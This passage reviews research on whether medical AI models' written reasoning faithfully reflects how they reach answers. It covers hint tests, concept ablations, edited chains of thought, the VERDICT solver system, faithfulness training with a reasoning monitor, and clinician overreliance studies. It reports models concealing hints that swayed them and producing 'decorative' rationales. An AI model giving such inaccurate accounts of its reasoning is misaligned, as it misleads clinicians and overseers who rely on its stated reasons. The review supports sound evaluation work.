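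*MedOmni-45°* (Ji, Guo and colleagues, 2025) is a larger hint test. The researchers wrote 14 misleading hints for each of 1,804 medical questions and collected about 189,000 responses from seven models. The hints were of seven types, including a user's suggestion, a supposed guideline and a claim about the model's own previous answer. GPT-4o acknowledged the hints about 20–30% of the time, while QwQ-32B, an open model trained to reason at length, did so 84% of the time. The researchers could not score o4-mini-high because it often gave no visible reasoning.

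For two types of hint, acknowledgment averaged below 10%. One of these was the claim about a previous answer, which rarely changed the models' answers. Its low score is hard to interpret because the formula that Ji and colleagues print divides by all hinted questions, including those where the hint had no effect. A hint that rarely works would therefore score low even if the models disclosed it every time it changed their answer.

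### How doctors and lay readers rated the answers

Afolabi and colleagues also had each model answer 30 health questions from a public forum. Five physicians and ten lay people rated the answers from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written them.

| Average rating | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical accuracy (physicians) | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.49 |
| Completeness (physicians) | 4.19 | 3.24 | 2.98 |
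| Potential harm (physicians; lower is better) | 1.69 | 2.03 | 2.04 |
| Trustworthiness (lay readers) | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Ease of understanding (lay readers) | 3.83 | 4.03 | 4.20 |

The physicians saw clear differences between the models, but the lay readers trusted all three about equally and found the least accurate one easiest to understand. For individual answers, lay trust was almost unrelated to the physicians' accuracy ratings for ChatGPT-5 (correlation 0.03), only weakly related for Claude (0.12), and moderately related for Gemini (0.47). These correlations could easily change in a larger study, because there were few raters, most of the lay readers were in their twenties or younger, and agreement within each group was only moderate.

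Afolabi and colleagues describe the physicians' ratings as measures of faithfulness, but they measure the quality of the advice.

### The newborn case

Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran a similar ablation test on six other models and 150 MedQA questions. Each model named three to five clinical concepts behind its answer. The researchers removed the mention of one concept at a time from the question and asked again. Let C be the set of cited concepts, A(q) the answer to the full question, and A(q∖c) the answer after the removal of concept c. Their causal faithfulness score is

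CFS = |{c ∈ C : A(q∖c) ≠ A(q)}| / |C|

which is the share of cited concepts whose removal changes the answer.

In the worked example, GPT-4o-mini had to choose which further finding to expect in a newborn girl with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a single great vessel leaving the heart. Her mother had taken lithium and had a history of alcohol use disorder. The model chose a low level of parathyroid hormone, which fits DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder.

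| Cited concept | Answer after removal |
|---|---|
| Abnormal physical features | Unchanged |
| Heart defects | Changed |
| Mother's substance use | Unchanged |
| DiGeorge syndrome | Changed |
| Underactive parathyroid glands | Changed |

Three of the five removals changed the answer, so the score is 3/5 = 0.60. Bolla and colleagues call the other two concepts post hoc rationalisations.

In this example, DiGeorge syndrome and underactive parathyroid glands are the model's conclusions. Neither appears in the description of the baby that Bolla and colleagues print, so it is unclear what text they removed. GPT-4o-mini also changed its answer in one of three reworded versions of the question meant to keep every clinical detail. Any removal involves some rewording, so at least one of the three changes that followed removals could have come from the rewording instead.

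The average score across all models and questions was 0.233, with correct answers scoring lower (0.212) than incorrect ones (0.398). Bolla and colleagues call this a "correctness paradox" and suggest that models often reach correct answers by a shortcut, then add plausible clinical language.

### Rationalisation, redundancy or chance

Their explanation may be right for some answers, but two others fit the same numbers.

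One possible reason for the low scores is redundancy. An easy exam question often contains several clues that are each enough to answer it, so a model could use them all and still score low because removing one doesn't change its answer. Scores did rise with difficulty. MiniMax-M2.5 averaged 0.035 on easy questions and 0.382 on hard ones, and 102 of the 150 questions were easy. Removing a symptom changed the answer 19.2% of the time, the lowest rate for any type of clue, perhaps because exam questions tend to list several symptoms of the same disease.

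Chance could also account for a good part of GPT-4o-mini's causal faithfulness score of 0.25, if the ablation runs were as random as the repeated runs. The model gave its most common answer in 92% of repeated runs on average. At that rate, on a question with only one alternative answer, two identical queries would give different answers about 15% of the time (2 × 0.92 × 0.08 ≈ 0.15). Bolla and colleagues report no control in which they asked the unaltered question again for comparison.

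Chance would also give higher scores to incorrect answers, since models probably vary more on the questions they get wrong. It would also explain the researchers' other finding that the more consistently a model answered a question, the lower its score. The researchers take this finding as a warning that consistent answers may come from stable shortcuts.

Their comparison between models has a similar weakness. Pairs of models gave the same answer 81.2% of the time but shared only 8.8% of their cited concepts. The second figure is the number of shared concepts divided by the number of distinct concepts across the two lists, so two lists of five with one concept in common would score 1/9, or about 11%. The low overlap may not mean that the models agreed for different reasons, because lists from repeated runs of a single model also overlapped by only about 3–14%, even though the full texts of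 its reasoning were quite similar. The measure probably counts "heart defects" and "single great vessel" as different concepts. If so, it is a poor test of whether two models relied on the same evidence.

Repeating the unaltered question and removing all the cited concepts at once would help distinguish these explanations. Bolla and colleagues list removing several concepts at once as future work.

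### Editing the model's own reasoning

Both ablation studies altered the question but not the model's reasoning. In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) altered the question and the reasoning in turn, testing 14 models on four sets of medical exam questions.

In the first test, researchers changed a clinical detail in the question, for example by reversing the severity of a condition, negating a finding or swapping the patient's age or sex. In 72.9% of these cases, the chain of thought did not mention the new detail and the answer stayed the same. When "acute mountain sickness" became "chronic mountain sickness", Llama-3.1-8B still wrote about the acute form and recommended the same drug. Two clinicians checked 197 altered questions and found the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them, so keeping the same answer was usually acceptable. But a reader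 would still expect the reasoning to mention the new detail.

Researchers cut, deleted or swapped steps in the chains of thought of 14 models and let each model continue. Accuracy changed by no more than 1.6 percentage points for 11 of them. The researchers also asked nine of the models to answer without any chain of thought, and the median accuracy was about the same.

The last result is the most convincing, because it shows that most of these models did not need written steps for these questions. It does not show that they ignored the steps when they wrote them. The models also still had the question when the researchers edited the chain, so they could work out the answer again. Xu and colleagues call the chains "decorative", meaning that they do not determine the answer, and note that an unfaithful chain would also have to misdescribe what did determine it.

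The two clinicians examined 75 of the changed answers and agreed that 10 were harmful. In one case, the answer for a patient who appeared to have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, changed from urgent to non-urgent after a change in demographic details.

Most models in this study were small open ones, and Xu and colleagues had no chain-of-thought text for the three commercial ones. *Position, Not Provenance* (2026) extends the method to models that read medical images, by changing a detail such as left or right in the model's own reasoning and checking whether the answer changes to match. It also cautions that a model whose answer follows the edit may be using its reasoning or may only be following text that looks authoritative.

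### A test on hospital records

The best evidence for redundancy comes from hospital records. *Agentic LLM reasoning in pediatric diabetes outcome prediction from multimodal medical records* (Palacios, Qi and colleagues, 2026) presents Cedar, a system built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Cedar reads the first 18 months of a young diabetes patient's record, predicts outcomes at 24 months, such as high blood pressure, and lists the values in the record that support each prediction. Only 4 of 70,246 cited values failed to match the patient's chart.

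The researchers then hid parts of 110 records and measured how far the predicted probability moved:

| Values hidden | Effect on the predicted probability |
|---|---|
| Everything Cedar had not cited | Average change of 0.05 |
| One cited value at a time | Change of 0.10 or more for 8% of values in type 2 diabetes and 5% in type 1 |
| The ten most important cited values together | Average change of 0.32 |
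| Ten values chosen at random | Average change of 0.065 |

Removing ten of the values Cedar cited changed its prediction about five times as much as removing ten at random, so the cited values mattered as a group. Tests that removed only one value at a time would have made them seem to have as little effect as the reasons in the exam studies. Measuring a probability also helped, because it can show a partial effect that wouldn't change a multiple-choice answer.

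This shows that a low score on single removals is weak evidence that the exam models did not use their stated reasons, though it does not prove that they did. Cedar also had an advantage because it cited about 28 values per prediction, and a list that long is likely to include most of what matters. A rationale with three reasons is much more likely to omit something important. The test also did not establish that Cedar's prose correctly described how it weighed the values.

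Cedar's mistakes were not easy to spot, even though its citations were faithful. Two specialists read Cedar's evidence and reasoning without seeing its predicted probability. On 29 of Cedar's 31 errors, at least one specialist reached the same wrong conclusion.

### What the tests have not covered

Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, reviewed methods for scoring clinical reasoning. They divided clinical reasoning into six parts, such as summarising the patient's problem, handling uncertainty and following changes over time, and found that the methods covered faithfulness least well. They identified only one clinical ablation study, by Afolabi and colleagues. Their search was not exhaustive, and both Bolla and colleagues and Xu and colleagues had published clinical ablation studies before the review was last revised.

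The main gap they describe is still open. They found no faithfulness test for free-text reasoning over a long patient record, where a later entry may overrule an earlier one. For example, a scan might rule out a diagnosis that five older notes still mention. Cedar comes closest, but it works mainly from measurements and codes, and the researchers measured a probability. An assistant that reads a nurse's note and writes advice is harder to test. If an engineer removes the remark about anxiety, "discharge" may become "discharge, and return if the pain comes back", and someone has to decide whether that counts as a change.

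Exam questions are a poor substitute for real cases. Jiang and colleagues cite work in which a leading model's accuracy on exam questions only weakly predicted its accuracy on them. An exam question also supplies the relevant facts in a few sentences and limits the answer to a handful of options.

The findings are also limited to older models. Companies have since replaced ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and GPT-4o-mini is older still. Newer models may disclose hints more often, or they may need written steps even less. A hospital cannot tell from the published percentages, so it would have to test the version it uses.

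### How many papers rely on chains of thought

Many papers nonetheless rely on chains of thought as explanations. Barez and colleagues surveyed 1,000 papers and found that 217 did so for their central claims. Of these, 186 used them in their main method, for example to diagnose a model's errors, and 31 used them to argue that a system was safe or open to human oversight. Another 152 presented the chain of thought to readers as an explanation but did not base their methods or arguments on it.

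The share was higher in medicine, at 14 of 35 papers. In one typical use, a system reads a chest scan, estimates the likelihood of lung cancer and writes out the steps to its conclusion, which its developers describe as more transparent. Thirty-five papers are too few for a precise estimate. GPT-4o did the initial sorting from excerpts, but the researchers added further checks, some manual, for medicine and other high-stakes fields. The overall share did not decline during the period they covered, which ended in June 2025, before Ji and colleagues published their hint test and before the ablation studies on medical questions.

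## Systems in which the stated reasons determine the decision

Hint and ablation tests check for a link between a model's stated reasons and its answer after the model has produced both. Engineers can also build a system that computes the decision from the stated reasons. When a nurse adds up a points score, for example, the points determine the result, so nobody needs an experiment to find out whether they affected it.

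### Models that serve as their own explanation

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that developers should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain black boxes, which are models that are too complicated to follow or that a company keeps secret. The explanations Rudin criticizes are simpler models that imitate the black box. An imitation that matched the black box everywhere could replace it, so the explanation must be wrong somewhere, and the user doesn't know where.

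This argument applies less directly to written rationales, which can be faithful without reproducing the whole model. But the user still doesn't know which rationales are wrong.

Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. COMPAS takes more than 130 inputs, but a model with three if-then rules based only on age and the number of past crimes predicts about as accurately. The short model also leaves less room for clerical mistakes. If staff mistype 1% of entries, the chance that a form with 130 entries contains at least one error is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰ ≈ 0.73. A judge who reads the three rules can also see that they don't use the seriousness of the current charge. COMPAS doesn't use it either, but Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this.

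### How much accuracy simple models give up

Rudin argues that simple models need not be less accurate than complex ones when the data come in tables with meaningful columns, though many researchers assume they are. In a project to predict failures in New York's power grid, the methods differed by at most 1% in accuracy, and the team gained more by reading the simple models and correcting the data.

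*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) explains why a simple model can predict about as well as a complex one. Many outcomes are partly random, so two patients with identical records may fare differently. No model can then predict perfectly, many different models do about equally well, and some of those are likely to be simple. Complex neural networks dominate in images and language, where there is little of this randomness. For example, a photograph of a chair always contains a chair.

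Results from other researchers partly support this. *Systematic evaluation of predictive models for futile recanalization before thrombectomy* reviewed models that predict which stroke patients will not benefit from clot removal. It found a mean AUC of 0.83 for regression models and 0.81 for machine learning, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But in *An interpretable data-driven approach to optimizing clinical fall risk assessment* (2025), a black box performed better than the interpretable model, though the interpretable model still improved on the hospital's existing tool.

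The choice of simple model also matters. *XNNTab* (2025) compares methods on seven datasets using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms. On one dataset, logistic regression scored 0.78 and the best black box 0.82. On another, the scores were 0.36 and 0.97, but a decision tree, another simple model, reached 0.93. A hospital therefore can't know whether a simple model will be accurate enough until it has tried several on its own data. Training may also take longer. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that those designed to produce the sparsest models were significantly slower to train.

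### How VERDICT derives a decision

Points scores and decision trees need a table of values, but much of a patient's record is prose. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) presents VERDICT, a system that decides whether a patient is eligible for a clinical trial. Language models read the trial's criteria and the patient's record, and a *solver* makes the decision. A solver is a program that checks whether a set of logical and numerical constraints can all be true at once.

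The paper defines an accountable decision-maker as a function that takes a set of requirements y, a case x and a set of policies Π, and returns four things:

DECIDE(y, x, Π) = (d, γ, ρ, δ)

Here d is the decision and γ is the *trace*, the logical derivation of the decision from the inputs. The policies are rules for missing information, such as "if the record does not mention a medicine, assume the patient does not take it". The *assumptions* ρ are values that the decision relies on but that neither the case nor the policies establish. The *pivotal conditions* δ are those that would reverse the decision if they changed.

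The definition implies that changing the pivotal conditions must change the decision, a property the paper calls *self-faithfulness*. An ablation test checks for something similar, but here the system's design guarantees it.

VERDICT produces the four outputs as follows:

1. A language model rewrites the trial's criteria as a formula made up of single conditions, such as an age limit or a diagnosis.
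2. A language model searches the record for the value of each condition. It marks the value "observed" if the record gives it, "imputed" if a policy supplies it, and "unresolved" if neither does.
3. The solver checks whether the formula and the known values can all hold together. If they can, the patient is eligible. Unresolved conditions may take whatever value helps.
4. The solver reports the values it chose for the unresolved conditions as assumptions.
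5. The solver finds a smallest set of changes that would reverse the result.
6. A language model turns all this into prose for the clinician.

### One eligibility decision by hand

Suppose a trial accepts people aged 18 to 65 who have high blood pressure, do not take a blood thinner, and have a kidney function value of at least 60. With ∧ for "and" and ¬ for "not", the formula is

(18 ≤ age ≤ 65) ∧ pressure ∧ ¬thinner ∧ (kidney ≥ 60)

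The only policy is the one about medicines. Two patients apply:

| Condition | First patient | Second patient |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 58 (observed) | 70 (observed) |
| High blood pressure | Yes (observed) | Yes (observed) |
| Blood thinner | No (imputed) | Yes (observed) |
| Kidney function | Unknown (unresolved) | 75 (observed) |

For the first patient, any kidney value of 60 or more makes the whole formula true, so she is eligible. The solver lists "kidney function is at least 60" as an assumption. Any one of four changes would reverse the decision: a low kidney result, a blood thinner, a 66th birthday or normal blood pressure. VERDICT's method gives every change the same weight, so the solver may return any of them. The trial's staff would most want to know about the kidney test, which appears in the list of assumptions.

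The second patient is ineligible because her age and her blood thinner each contradict the formula. The solver has to drop both values to satisfy it, so both are pivotal. She learns that stopping the blood thinner would not get her into the trial. The solver handles this kind of overdetermination by searching over combinations, and in the paper's tests it took only a few milliseconds per patient.

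### How VERDICT performed

The researchers tested VERDICT on two sets of synthetic patient descriptions paired with real trials. On the first set, of 552 pairs, VERDICT running on GPT-4.1 agreed with the reference labels 90.2% of the time, compared with 87.9% for the best matcher that used only a language model. This small lead is weak evidence because a panel of GPT-5 judges supplied the labels. The second set had 363 pairs with official human judgments. VERDICT's F1 score there was 0.83 with GPT-5-mini, compared with 0.78 for the best matcher without a solver. Another system with a solver scored only 0.70, so a solver alone does not guarantee good results.

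The differences were larger for consistency. The researchers gave the language-model matchers explicit policies for missing information and even applied the policies to each condition for them, but the matchers reached the required decision in only 71–81% of cases. A solver treats the same encoded facts the same way every time.

To test self-faithfulness, the researchers took patients whom a matcher had rejected, removed the matcher's stated reasons for rejection from their records, and ran it again. The best language-model matcher changed its decision in 65.0% of valid cases and the worst in 26.6%. VERDICT changed its decision in 84.3%. It fell short of 100% because a language model had to reread each record after it was edited, and some edits were faulty. A clinician who checked 15 of VERDICT's edited records found only seven clinically valid. Correcting for invalid edits gives an estimate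 of 80.9%, with a confidence interval from 56% to 95%.

In blinded comparisons, a clinician preferred VERDICT's rationale to one competitor's in 13 of 16 cases and to another's in 11 of 16. However, the clinician reviewers were co-authors of the paper. Their ratings also measure only how useful the rationales seemed.

### What the solver guarantees

The system guarantees that the decision follows from the encoded criteria, facts and policies, and that the trace, assumptions and pivotal conditions are correct for that encoding. It does not guarantee that the encoding matches the trial's text or the patient's record. A language model does the encoding and may misread either one, so the unverified step is now the encoding rather than the reasoning.

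The researchers found that at least four of the 40 trials they audited had an incompletely encoded numerical range, such as "aged 18 to 65" encoded only as "at least 18". If the worked example contained that mistake, the system would judge a 70-year-old who took no blood thinner eligible, and its derivation would still follow correctly from the encoded rules.

Such errors were fairly rare. A language model that checked 348 criteria judged 94.3% of them fully correct, with incomplete ranges counted separately. Misread criteria changed 10 of the 363 decisions. Missing information accounted for 31 of the 59 cases in which VERDICT disagreed with the official judgments. In one published example, VERDICT declared a 65-year-old man eligible for a trial on blood clots in the lung because nothing on record ruled him out. His record confirmed only his age, and VERDICT listed 12 items to check at the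 first visit.

The guarantee also does not cover the final prose. In another published rationale, for a boy with suspected sleep apnoea, VERDICT lists "no change in medications affecting sleepiness" as a criterion he meets, but later lists changes in those medications as still to be confirmed. Either the encoding or the prose has presented a gap in the record as a finding.

A reader can at least find these errors by inspecting the encoded facts. But the researchers warn that reviewers may mistake a formal trace for proof of the whole decision and check the extracted facts less carefully.

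### Reading "low risk" from the notes

Suppose the hospital rebuilds its chest-pain assistant in this way. The rule recommends discharge if the ECG and the troponin are normal, the pain began at least three hours before the blood test, and the risk score is three or less. If the record does not say when the pain began, the system lists the timing as an assumption, which the original assistant did not mention.

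But VERDICT's treatment of unresolved conditions would be dangerous in the emergency department. An unresolved condition does not exclude a patient from a trial, which makes sense because staff will examine her before she enrols. The same rule would send home patients whose records are incomplete. The hospital would have to reverse it, so that an unresolved condition blocks discharge.

The risk score causes a subtler problem. Suppose one item gives zero points if the description of the pain is not suspicious and one point if it is moderately suspicious, and the patient has three points from the other items. A language model reads the notes, including the remark that the patient "seems anxious", and classes the pain as not suspicious. The total is three, so the solver correctly derives "low risk" and "discharge". Without the remark, the model might have given one point, in which case the total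 would have been four and the patient would not have been discharged.

The trace would show zero points for the pain and describe the rule accurately, but it would not show the remark's influence, because that came in before the rule applied. The safety investigator would now know which step to test, however, and could rerun it with and without the remark, comparing a single number instead of two pieces of advice. The hospital could also reduce the room for hidden influence by taking the age and troponin value straight from its databases and asking the clinician to score the pain.

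### Training models to disclose what changed their answer

Developers can also try to make a model's own reasons more faithful while still letting it make the decision. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) start from a hint test, which adds a cue such as the user's opinion to the prompt. A second model, the simulator, reads the reasoning that the first model wrote with the cue present and predicts what the first model would have answered without it. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its reasoning to state the cue's influence, and repeats this until the simulator predicts correctly. Training then makes the first model more likely to produce the rewritten reasoning and less likely to produce the original.

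In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat a donut her husband had been saving, and adds that she thinks it wasn't. Before training, the model gpt-oss-120b called the offence minor and agreed with her. After training, it wrote that people would typically judge the act unacceptable, but that it would adjust its response to her view. It gave the same answer both times because the method rewards disclosure but does not discourage the model from following cues like her opinion.

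On one set of logic questions, a monitor that read the model's reasoning initially caught 12% of the cases in which a cue changed the answer. After the model was trained, the monitor caught 87%, with false alarms below 3%. Instructing models to be faithful or to reason for longer helped much less. Training also improved detection for cues that were not in the training data and, in a smaller model, on medical exam questions. It usually lowered accuracy by one or two percentage points.

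The gains were much smaller for other kinds of change. When the researchers altered the questions more freely, for example by asking about a different substance, the simulator's accuracy rose by only about two points. Cues against an answer also remained hard to detect. On a measure that combines detections and false alarms, the score for these cues rose from 53% to 57%, while the score for cues in favour of an answer rose from 34% to 72%. A remark that makes a heart attack seem less likely may be closer to a cue against an answer. Because the trained model still computes its answer in the usual way, a hospital would have to keep running hint tests.

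### Models with sparser internals

Another approach applies Rudin's idea to language models by making their internal computation simple enough to read. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models at OpenAI for *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. Nearly all the weights in these models, the numerical connections between parts of the network, were zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. The researchers then looked for the smallest part of each model, or *circuit*, that could do a given task. The sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

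One task was to close a quoted string in Python code with the matching quotation mark. The circuit has nine connections. One part detects the opening mark, another identifies whether it is single or double, and a third copies that information to the end of the text. For a similar task with nested brackets, the researchers saw that the model averaged a signal over the whole text, and they correctly predicted that a very long list would make it fail. Correctly predicting an unexpected failure like this is much better evidence of understanding than a plausible description.

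In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether a short description could predict when a single weight matters. They found reliable descriptions for 15% and 10% of the nonzero weights sampled from two sparse models, and for 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary ones, so most nonzero weights remain unexplained even in sparse models.

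Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues consider it infeasible to build leading models this way. A year later, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still describes keeping such models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights as a challenge. The method is still far from producing a hospital assistant that can read a triage note.

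### Decisions that fit rules and decisions that resist them

Rules work best where people have already written definite criteria. Trial eligibility is mostly like this, as are insurance discounts that end after an accident and benefits with an income limit. Points scores suit predictions based on a modest number of recorded facts, especially when chance limits how accurate any model could be.

Decisions are hard to reduce to rules when the input is a scan or a conversation, because nobody can write down what makes a shadow on an X-ray look like a tumour. The same is true when the criteria call for judgment, because someone still has to decide whether pain is "suspicious" or a patient is "medically unstable". Some criteria depend on facts that no record contains, and VERDICT made three of its errors by enforcing such criteria. Diagnosis is even harder, because the doctor doesn't start with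 a complete list of possible illnesses or of the facts that might matter.

Many decisions combine firm rules with judgment. In the chest-pain case, the hospital could write firm rules for the ECG, the troponin and the timing of the blood test. The clinician would still judge the description of the pain and whether the patient has someone at home that night, and the record could list those judgments as hers.

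## Whether written reasons help people catch errors

A rationale can be useful without being faithful. Suppose a model gives 89 and 97 as the factors of 8,633. Finding those factors by hand takes a while, but anyone can check them in a minute by multiplying, however the model produced them. Similarly, the three reasons for discharge might help a competent clinician see that the advice was wrong, even if they had nothing to do with how the assistant produced it.

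Someone can accept all the evidence from tests on models alone that written reasons are unfaithful, and still argue that they help people catch errors. Researchers can test this by giving people advice, some of it wrong, with and without reasons, and counting how many of their decisions are correct.

Reasons might change how often people are right when the advice is right, how often they are right when it is wrong, and how confident they feel. Average accuracy combines the first two effects. If the advice is right in a share p of cases, and people are right in a share R of those cases and a share W of the rest, then

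average accuracy = pR + (1 − p)W

Reasons that persuade people to follow advice whether or not it is right raise R and lower W. When p is well above one half, the average can rise even though people catch fewer errors. W is therefore the figure to check for *overreliance*, which means following a system's wrong advice when the user could have known better.

### Wrong advice without reasons

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) tested 27 radiologists, who each graded 50 mammograms with help from what they believed was a new AI system. The system suggested a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks, and gave no written reasons. Its suggestions were right for all of the first ten mammograms, which built trust in the system, and wrong for 12 of the other 40. Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category 79.7% of the time when the suggestion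 was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced radiologists.

These numbers probably overstate the danger in ordinary practice. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, notes that systems in clinical use err far less often than 12 times in 40, and that nobody's treatment depended on the readings. The paper also cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert, so the problem is not specific to AI.

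Experience did more to protect against AI errors in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), where nine readers examined brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated 63.3% unremarkable without the AI and only 23.3% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63.3% unremarkable both times.

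### Plain diagnoses, lists and step-by-step reasons

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways for a language model to present a diagnosis. In the study, 101 US radiologists typed in diagnoses for the same 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, each with a short description and one or two CT or MRI images. A group of 24 worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's output, including its mistakes. Of these, 24 got a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, 30 got a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short justification for each, and 23 got a step-by-step explanation that led to one diagnosis.

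| Format | GPT-4's (first) diagnosis right | Gain in accuracy over no AI, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) | Agreed with right diagnosis | Agreed with wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 15 of 20 cases | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 81.2–90.1% | 25.0–30.6% |
| List of five | 13 of 20 cases | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 75.0–87.7% | 63.3–80.0% |
| Step-by-step | 16 of 20 cases | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 90.8–94.0% | 30.4% |

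The last two columns contain ranges because the researchers reported cases with right and wrong explanations separately.

Only the step-by-step format clearly improved on working without AI. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that this format helps physicians recognise and correct the model's errors, but their figures support this only in comparison with the list. Radiologists who read the steps agreed with GPT-4's wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw a single diagnosis. Judging from the percentages and group sizes, they agreed in 28 of 92 answers with the steps and 34 of 120 with a single diagnosis. The 92 answers concern only four cases.

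Part of the gain in average accuracy probably came from GPT-4 itself, which got one more of the 20 cases right when it wrote out the steps than when it gave a single diagnosis. That case could account for up to five of the 7.2 percentage points by which the steps beat the single diagnosis. The steps still had an advantage in a statistical model that accounted for GPT-4's correctness. But when the researchers kept only the cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, radiologists scored 94.0% with the steps, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with the single diagnosis, and the steps had no significant benefit. Spitzer and colleagues reply that this analysis leaves out the cases where the AI's support made the most difference.

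The radiologists also may not have checked the steps closely. When GPT-4's diagnosis was right, they agreed with it 90.8% of the time when the explanation was also right and 94.0% when the explanation was wrong.

When the advice was wrong, readers did worst with the list, even though it offered alternatives. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that readers take the five named options for a complete set and stop thinking of others. This can't fully explain the result, because the right diagnosis was second on the list in three of the seven cases where the first item was wrong.

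A doctor who agrees with an AI's wrong diagnosis might have made the same mistake unaided. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) measured how often this happens in 260 simulated consultations conducted by 13 family doctors. In some consultations, an AI assistant showed the doctor possible diagnoses with brief rationales, and in the rest it ran unseen in the background. When its main suggestion was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis agreed with it 55.8% of the time if they could see it and 38.8% if they could not, a difference that may be due to chance. The doctors' top three diagnoses included the right one in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant visible and 62.3% with it hidden. The doctors never saw suggestions without rationales, so the experiment can't show what the rationales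 contributed. One of the three authors is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

### Chain of thought after a wrong list

*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of a model's reasoning separately from that of its suggestions. Twenty-eight physicians at a hospital in Chengdu, from recent trainees to consultants in blood diseases, each diagnosed five patients from admission records. They diagnosed each patient first unaided, then after seeing ten suggestions from ChatGPT-o1, and then after reading its chain of thought and analysis. The suggestions improved their scores, mainly among the less experienced, but the reasoning made no significant further difference.

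The researchers then compared the odds that a physician failed to improve after a list of ten wrong suggestions, which they call "biased" output, with the odds after a list that contained the right diagnosis. The odds ratio was 45.9 for the second diagnosis and 54.2 for the third, so the chain of thought did not reduce the effect. The 95% confidence intervals run from 6.2 to 5,868 and from 7.3 to 6,921, so the rise from 45.9 to 54.2 is no evidence that the reasoning made things worse. Intervals this wide usually arise when an outcome almost never occurs in one of the groups, and physicians probably almost never improved after a biased list.

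The ratios also don't distinguish a physician who kept a wrong diagnosis from one who gave up a right one, and a list without the right diagnosis could hardly help anyone find it. So the experiment shows that reading the chain of thought did not lead physicians to the diagnosis the model had missed, but it doesn't show how many of them were misled. The physicians rated the output as less useful when it was biased, but they gave these ratings after learning the true diagnosis.

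### Explanations for primary care doctors and the public

DHInsights's *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (August 2026) reported that explanations from a language model gave clinicians a 17.7% improvement, compared with 25.8% for the AI's prediction alone. These figures, which are percentage points, come from *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025). In that study, 153 primary care physicians with an average of six years' experience looked at photographs of skin conditions and typed in up to three diagnoses. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time.

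The difference between the two improvements was not statistically significant (P = 0.268), with a confidence interval from 20.7 points worse with the explanations to 4.4 points better. MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, the university's summary of the work, states that clinicians performed best with the prediction alone. That is true of the averages in this experiment, but repeating it with another 153 physicians might well give the opposite order.

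Wrong AI predictions hardly changed the physicians' accuracy, whichever explanation they saw. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the physicians' expertise, and a comparison with 320 medical students gives that some support, since the students deferred to the AI more often on the same task. But the physicians were right only 11.5% of the time, so their accuracy could not have fallen much. It also would not have changed if a physician had replaced one wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis.

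Explanations had a clearer effect on people without medical training. Xu and colleagues asked 623 of them to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. Each person saw 12 images, and the AI was right about ten of them.

| What the AI showed | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
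| Heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| Similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| Written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

The average gain is 10/12 × 13.4 − 2/12 × 21.1 ≈ 7.7 points with the written explanation and 10/12 × 8.6 − 2/12 × 14.6 ≈ 4.7 points with the prediction alone. So the explanation raised average accuracy, even though it made people worse at catching errors. If the AI had been right less than about 58% of the time, and the changes in the table had stayed the same, the explanation would have lowered average accuracy compared with the prediction alone. The explanation's quality seems to have mattered little, since MIT IMES reports that non-experts found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic.

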